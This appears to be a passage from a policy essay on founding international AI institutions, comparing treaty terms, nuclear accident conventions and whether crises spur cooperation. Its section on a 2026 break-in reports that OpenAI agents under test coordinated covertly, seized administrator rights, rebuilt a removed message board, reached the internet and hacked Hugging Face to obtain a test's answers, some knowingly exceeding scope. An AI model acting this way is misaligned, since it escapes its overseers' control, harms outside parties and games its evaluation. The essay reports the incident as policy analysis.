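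Founding an institution with a private donor's money leads to dependence and suspicion later. Governments may leave the donor to keep paying, which is another form of free riding, and the donor's priorities may shape the institution's work. Suspicion would be worse for an AI institution, since many of the largest fortunes come from technology companies that it might have to restrain.

### Treaties that expire

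States bargain hard over rules that will bind them for decades. A treaty with an end date lowers the stakes, because a government that accepts poor terms can negotiate again when the treaty expires. In the earlier example of two states with rival terms, each had much less reason to hold out when the body would be useful for only a few years.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, had an initial term of 25 years. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted it to be permanent, but West Germany, Italy and others did not want to give up the weapons permanently under a treaty whose effects they could not foresee. The compromise was that 25 years after the treaty took effect in 1970, a majority of members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods, with no option to end it immediately.

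In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent, but they had to negotiate new concessions to do so. States without nuclear weapons obtained a tougher review process and a promise to finish negotiating a nuclear test ban treaty by 1996. Arab states obtained a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Once the treaty was permanent, these states could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the nuclear powers kept their weapons. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all ended without an agreed final document.

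A short term also makes an institution less valuable to found. At a discount rate of 5%, a body that brings its members a net benefit of 2 a year is worth 40 today if it lasts forever, about 28 if it lasts 25 years, and about 15 if it lasts ten. If the founding cost is 20, members who doubt that they could renew the body would found it for a 25-year term but not for a ten-year one.

A treaty can require regular reviews instead of setting an expiry date. Members of the Montreal Protocol assess the science at least every four years, and a qualified majority can tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The new limits bind all members without another round of ratification. An AI treaty could let members update its list of tests or its computing threshold in the same way. However, states may hesitate to join if others can later outvote them.

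### Waiting for a crisis

All these devices assume that states are willing to negotiate, which Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt. In their Chatham House paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, they argue that the United States has no reason to constrain its own industry through treaties, that China cannot accept outside access to its models, and that better-designed summits will not change this. Rapid progress may come only after an AI crisis makes the consequences of inaction too severe.

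On their account, a crisis shortens the time for decisions, weakens the parties that could normally block them, and temporarily focuses attention. Whether lasting rules follow depends on whether people see the event as a shared threat and accept someone's authority to act, whether organisations already exist to carry out decisions, and whether the main parties' interests align.

The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions. Every major economy suffered, regulators understood how the damage had spread, and central banks and finance ministries could act quickly. Governments agreed on stricter capital rules for banks and created the Financial Stability Board, though the Board replaced a weaker existing forum. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules.

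Chesterman claims more broadly that major change in global institutions *requires* a crisis. The League of Nations followed the First World War, the UN followed the Second, and the IAEA followed the bombing of Hiroshima. An earlier article in Just Security says that AI has produced no comparable shock. But the IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, whereas the Baruch Plan, proposed within a year of the bombing, failed. The Montreal Protocol is a different kind of counterexample. Scientists alarmed the public in 1985 by reporting a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, but governments acted before most of the expected harm to people had occurred.

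The two nuclear accident conventions of 1986 are the strongest example supporting the crisis argument. The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April, and the Soviet government did not announce it until two days later, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Experts met in Vienna that summer and drafted both treaties in about four weeks. One requires countries to report accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how they can help one another. States adopted both on 26 September, five months after the explosion, and the reporting treaty took effect a month later.

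After Chernobyl, governments agreed quickly on treaties covering notification and assistance in nuclear accidents, partly because the treaties required little of them. Each needed only three ratifications to enter into force, and neither required safer reactors or inspections. The IAEA hosted the talks, and the guidelines it had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985 gave the drafters a starting point. Governments did not adopt a treaty on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports.

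Other disasters led to less:

- **Anthrax letters, 2001.** The United States had rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in July. That autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five people there. In December it still pressed for an end to the negotiations.
- **Fukushima, 2011.** Switzerland proposed binding new safety requirements for nuclear plants. In 2015 governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.
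- **WannaCry, 2017.** This malicious program infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Wilkinson and colleagues credit it with stronger national cyber agencies and clearer norms, but it produced no new international body.
- **COVID-19.** Governments adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began. They left the most disputed part, on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them, for later.

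Wilkinson and colleagues accept that not every crisis changes how the world is governed, and their cases are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how often crises do. Crises seem to speed up agreements that states had already partly prepared and that demand little of them. There is much less evidence that crises lead to inspections.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

AI had a crisis of its own in July 2026. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models had caused the breach during an internal test (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*).

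According to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, agents in separate test environments began leaving one another messages in May, apparently after one lacked a file it needed. Some gained administrator rights inside OpenAI, and a change they made caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI removed those rights and the message board. Within days the agents had built another board, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. Records of their reasoning suggest that some recognised they were going beyond the test's scope and carried on. The evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

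Many of the steps that people might now credit to the OpenAI hacking incident were already under way when it happened, although some security experts had said for years that it would take a "Three Mile Island for AI" to make governments act. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, trace the change in American policy to April, when the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security officials. The June executive order on testing and two weeks of export controls on Anthropic's models followed. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold AI safety talks in May.

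| Step | Date in 2026 | Connection with the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| US-China agreement to hold AI talks | May | None; came first |
| American order on voluntary testing | June | None; came first |
| Signing of the World AI Cooperation Organization's treaty | 16 July | None; China had proposed the body a year earlier |
| White House testing framework | August | Probably small; carried out the June order |
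| Tighter monitoring, slower research and a delayed model at OpenAI | August | Direct response |
| Bill requiring labs to be able to shut down their models | By early September | Largely a response |
| US-China incident channel | September | Possible influence on its subject |

The direct responses were all domestic or corporate. Anthropic and Meta also searched their records and found similar incidents. Members of Congress wrote to the labs demanding information, and Representative Greg Casar called for mandatory testing and international cooperation.

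The incident channel is the only international step that the break-in may have helped to cause. *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that before the September talks, American officials wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that labs in both countries "police themselves" and share information. The events of July could explain this agenda, but so could the alarm over Mythos in April. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. By early December, four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the two governments had published no rules for the channel, whereas states were ready to adopt two treaties about that long after Chernobyl.

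Wilkinson and colleagues' four conditions help to explain the difference. The damage was small and fell mainly on one company. That company and OpenAI are both based in the United States, so no foreign government had been wronged, whereas Chernobyl's fallout had crossed many borders.

People also drew opposite lessons from the incident. Hugging Face had defended itself with a Chinese model because the leading American models refused requests that looked like hacking. Its chief executive concluded that defenders need open models without such restrictions. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, wanted American policy to support open models that could compete with China's. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict open models instead. An incident may not lead to cooperation if it makes a government want better models than its rival's.

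### Drafting before the crisis

If a small crisis changes little, advocates of a strong institution might have to wait for a larger one. Chesterman and Hall object that a world that waits for the first AI crisis before building serious institutions will already have failed. Their objection is strongest if nobody could recover from that crisis. Suppose a crisis would raise the chance of founding a strict body from 10% to 60%, but one crisis in five would be beyond repair. Waiting would then give a 48% chance of founding the body instead of 10%, but also a 20% chance of the disaster it was meant to prevent.

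Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" agreements that states could adopt quickly when the politics change, rather than wait passively for a crisis, which they do not consider desirable. Chatham House's example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added HFCs, a group of climate-warming gases, to the Montreal Protocol. An American-led draft was ready years before enough governments supported it. No disaster prompted the agreement, so a draft can be useful even without a crisis.

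Such a draft would fix the main obligations and the wording, and keep the rest in separate parts that negotiators could adapt to the event. Governments could also agree in advance on "red lines" that would trigger emergency reporting, such as an AI system helping to design a biological weapon. Such rules may be easier to agree on before a crisis, while nobody knows whose lab will cause it.

Drafting an agreement in advance saves time but leaves the hardest questions open. Chatham House would leave enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until states decide to bring the agreement into force. States disagree about these matters most, and in an emergency they would have to settle them in weeks.

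A treaty on reporting AI accidents would be the easiest to prepare. It could copy the 1986 convention, including its threshold of three ratifications, and the network of institutes could draft the definition of a reportable accident now. For inspections, the drafters would first need a method of checking data centres that both Washington and Beijing could accept. Engineers can develop and test one without waiting for a treaty or a disaster.
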